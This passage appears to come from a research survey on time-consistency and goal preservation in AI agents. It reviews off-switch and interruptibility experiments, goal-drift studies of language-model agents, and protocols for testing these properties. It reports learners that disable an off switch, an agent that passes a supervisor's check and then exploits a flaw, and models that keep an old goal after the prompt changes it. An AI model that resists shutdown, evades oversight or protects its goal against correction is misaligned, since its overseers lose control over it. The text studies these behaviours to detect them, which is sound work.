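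Holtman's layer can also be added to an agent that learns. In the 2019 paper, he suggests using it as an emergency stop for such agents, because they may manipulate the people who give them feedback. If the layer's payload were the integrated Bayesian rule, the fruit robot would ask the user what they want, and people could still replace the rule through the terminal. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' combined design, this robot would protect the code that makes it obey the replacement. But it would have to calculate two long-term values at every update, and it would still plan as if nobody would ever replace the rule.

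## Checking the two properties in trained agents

The proofs so far concern ideal agents that calculate the best plan exactly. A trained agent learns its behaviour from experience, and its code usually doesn't contain a utility function that anyone can read, so experimenters have to infer from its behaviour how it treats its later actions and its goal. This is easiest with small reinforcement learners, because experimenters can tell from the update rules what these agents learn to maximise.

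### Why Q-learning and SARSA differ

Q-learning and SARSA both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose it takes that action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The algorithm then moves Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′.
- SARSA uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

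Suppose the fruit robot receives a reward of 0.6 for each apple and 0.4 for each pear, without discounting. The short path to the apple tree passes an office, where half the time someone steers the robot to the pears. It then picks 10 pears for a total reward of 4, instead of 10 apples for 6. A longer path avoids the office but leaves time for only 9 apples, for a total of 5.4. Q-learning assigns the office a value of 6, the value of the best action there, so the robot learns to take the short path. SARSA assigns it a value of 5, the average of the two outcomes, so the robot learns to take the longer path. This is why Q-learning tends to be TI-ignoring and SARSA TI-considering.

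The person in the office changes the robot's actions but not its rewards. If the person sometimes swapped the reward signals instead, and the robot could see when, it would pick 10 pears for 6 after a swap. Both algorithms would then favour the short path. The algorithms learn from whatever signals arrive, so neither gives the robot a reason to protect the function that produces them. Experiments that override an agent's actions therefore show how the agent plans around its later behaviour, but not whether it would protect its reward function.

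### What the small learners did

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A robot that counts these interruptions as part of its job has a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted it to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so they treated an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy.

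They show the problem in a world with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second, where an operator may make it take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that maximises its actual reward never moves.

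Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning avoids this bias in the long run. An interruption affects which table entries the algorithm updates, but the update targets still use the best next action. The proof requires a finite number of states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, though their probability may approach 1. Standard SARSA doesn't avoid the bias, but a simple modification of it does.

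Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested larger learners with neural networks. In their test worlds, reaching the goal adds 50 to the agent's score, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the off-switch world, the agent must pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, but it can first step on a button that disables the freezing. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route scores 42 if the agent isn't frozen, and the detour to the button scores 38. When frozen episodes are included, the direct route averages about −29, so a pure reward maximiser would press the button.

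Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the behaviour of its current policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored it.

In a second world, a flask of whisky lies on the way to some gold. Drinking it gives a reward of 5 but makes the agent act at random most of the time. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because it computed its updates as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. With a SARSA update, it learned to walk around the flask. It also soon learned to avoid the whisky when its targets covered three steps of actual behaviour instead of one.

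Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an agent's response to modified actions doesn't depend simply on whether its algorithm learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*, like SARSA) or a different one (*off-policy*, like Q-learning). They compared two on-policy versions of SARSA. *Empirical* SARSA updates towards the action the agent carries out next, while *virtual* SARSA updates towards an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if someone overrides that action. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps changes that raise the total reward.

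In their main task, the agent chooses between a simulation and the real world, and can then do the job honestly or exploit a flaw. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3. One time in ten, the agent lands in the place it didn't choose. These rules give the average rewards in the table.

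| Algorithm | Behaviour in the oversight task | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Chooses the simulation, tries to exploit the flaw everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw there but works honestly in the simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

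An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. On the oversight task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The other two columns come from 15 runs each, with a smaller and slightly altered whisky world. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward behaviour, which was to pass the supervisor's check and then exploit the flaw. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious.

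The results also depend on how the programmer records an override. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after Leike and colleagues made it update on the action it had actually carried out. If the record instead contains the action the agent chose before the whisky randomised it, the randomness counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the flask. The same algorithm can therefore look TI-ignoring or TI-considering depending on this small choice in the code.

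More recently, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) ran language models in these worlds. Over five seeds in the off-switch world, they averaged 41.3 on the hidden safety score, close to the 42 for going straight to the goal. In the whisky world, one seed averaged 44.2, close to the 44 for walking around the flask. The models therefore seem to have left the button alone and avoided the whisky, while none of Langlois and Everitt's four algorithms did both. But the scores aren't enough to explain why, because a model that took the shortest route would also have ignored the button, and the models may have seen descriptions of these published worlds in their training data.

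All of these learners repeated the same short task many times, so they could learn what followed an interruption. An agent whose reward predictor changes once, months into a job, would have no such experience. Whether it resisted the change would depend on how it generalised from other situations, which these experiments do not measure.

### Keeping to an assigned goal

Language-model agents usually get their goal from a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation. In the experiments below, the model stays the same during the task, but its *context*, the text it has received and written so far, keeps growing. If its goal seems to change, the change must come from that text or from randomness in its answers.

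Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model in its system prompt either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used emails and news articles to pressure it towards the opposite goal. They measured *goal drift* by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal with the share in a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift score was 0.2.

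With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences saying that this goal was the agent's only one reduced drift significantly in every case. Much of the drift may therefore have come from an unclear prompt rather than an unstable goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then return to cutting emissions. This resembles the test for time-consistency because the original instructions cover a later situation, and the experimenters can check whether the agent follows them when it arises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents also failed to sell old holdings more often than they failed to buy the right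 new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku returned to buying low-emission stocks but kept more of its old ones the longer it had pursued profit.

To find the cause of the drift, the experimenters first replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text. Drift was much lower for almost every measure, so distance from the original instructions could not explain most of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that the agents were partly copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

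Newer models resist pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strengthened prompt, all of them showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulation where the models sorted a queue of hospital patients, most recovered much better, and only Qwen3 kept drifting noticeably. Resistance to drift in one setting is therefore weak evidence of resistance in another.

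One of their experiments superficially resembles a test of utility preservation. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit.

An agent that protected its old goal would behave this way, but so would one that hadn't noticed the new prompt or was copying its earlier actions. For Qwen3, copying seems more likely, since it also continued GPT-4o mini's drift away from its assigned goal. The experiment also didn't let any model give something up to prevent the change, so it can't show how much keeping the old goal was worth to the model. Arike and colleagues cite separate evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without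 being told to.

### Following a stated plan

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared the written plans of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B with their later actions. Each model wrote a plan, then chose one action at a time with the plan still in its context. A program checked whether the model had carried out all the checkable steps in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring model.

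| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 |
| Interactive web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 |

Longer plans failed more often, but they also contain more steps to miss. An agent whose goal never changed would complete 44 per cent of five-step plans and 32 per cent of seven-step plans if it completed each step in order with probability 0.85, independently of the others.

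The checking program is also imprecise. On 100 household runs, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with each other was 0.35, so people also often disagree about whether an agent has followed its plan.

An agent that departs from its plan is not necessarily inconsistent. If it finds the cup on the table, it can reasonably skip "search the cupboard". When Oota and colleagues made DeepSeek follow its initial plan without revising it, success rose from 48 to 56 per cent on household tasks but fell from 47 to 37 per cent on WebArena. Letting it revise the remaining steps raised household success to 63 per cent. A written list of steps is often a poor substitute for the full plan that the time-consistency test requires.

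In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) study 21,120 runs by programming agents, using four models and eight versions of an instructed plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved success. This suggests that agents sometimes stop following a plan because they lose track of it, not because they have come to prefer something else.

### Testing for inconsistency

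A tester has to show that the agent's later standard ranks its old plan below another one. For an agent whose reward predictor changes during the task, this could be done as follows:

1. Ask the agent what it will do in several possible situations, including the one that the test will use, and repeat the questions in fresh runs.
2. Save a copy of the agent, and let the original work and learn.
3. When the chosen situation arises, give both the saved copy and the original the same facts and options.
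4. Make leaving the plan slightly costly, so that a tie can't explain a switch.

The agent is inconsistent if the saved copy reliably keeps to the plan and the retrained original reliably gives something up to leave it. For example, if retraining swaps the fruit robot's two scores, 9 pears score 5.4 and 10 apples only 4. The robot should then drop its plan to pick 10 apples, even if switching uses up the time to pick one fruit. If both copies leave the plan, they may be responding to new facts, or the original answers may have been unreliable.

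For a language model that does not learn during the task, the tester can compare the model's choice in its full context with the choice of a fresh copy that gets only the goal, the plan and a neutral list of facts. A difference would show that something in the history affects the choice. The tester would still need the checks below to tell a changed goal from a lapse.

### Testing for preservation

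The offer test also works for trained agents, but the tester first has to use the agent's choices in unrelated tasks to estimate what it values. The tester also has to make the consequences of each offer actually happen within the test.

If the agent protects its goal, it should give up more reward to stop a change when it expects to lose more from that change, and none to stop a change that would leave its behaviour the same. It should also ignore a button that has the same label and penalty but no effect on its goal. An agent that blocks every change, however much reward it gives up, may only have learned to avoid buttons or updates.

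If the agent pays nothing to stop a harmful change but correctly predicts what it would do afterwards, it may be TI-ignoring.

### Ruling out other explanations

Forgetting, prompt sensitivity and imitation can all look like inconsistency or preservation.

| Rival explanation | Check before claiming inconsistency | Check before claiming preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Ask the agent to restate its goal and plan, then repeat the choice after a neutral reminder | Ask it what the new goal is and when it takes effect |
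| Prompt sensitivity | Reword the questions, and repeat each one immediately to measure ordinary disagreement | Describe the same change as a correction, an update and a replacement |
| Imitation | Replace the history with one in which an agent behaved differently | Remove examples of agents accepting or resisting changes, and use an unfamiliar setting |

The immediate repetition matters because language models often give different answers to the same question. An agent that always has an 80 per cent chance of picking apples will give different answers to two identical questions 32 per cent of the time. Only a reversal rate clearly above that level would suggest that something had changed.

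The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A model may therefore seem to discount inconsistently if a tester asks for its plan in a future-oriented prompt and its later choice in a present-oriented one, even though only the wording has changed.

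A model's explanation may not match its choice even within one answer. In an example from *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B wrote that it preferred $14 today to $280 in 19 days, gave a reason, and then chose the later payment. No time passed between the statement and the choice, so this was not a change of preference. Testers should therefore compare a model's choices with its other choices, rather than with its stated preferences, wherever they can.

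An agent may also remember its plan but lack the skill to carry it out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured what models believed in simple grid worlds and found that some failures came from how the models turned available information into action. Several models in the study by Menon and colleagues similarly recognised the right goal but didn't act on it effectively. If an agent can restate its plan but still leaves it, a tester should check whether it can carry out the same steps when someone else assigns them, because if it can't, the problem is one of skill.

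Before claiming that an agent preserves its goal, a tester also needs to check the agent's instructions. An agent whose prompt includes "never abandon this goal" may refuse a change only because it was told to. The tester can remove that sentence, or add a statement that the developer may change the goal at any time, and see whether the agent still gives something up to keep it.
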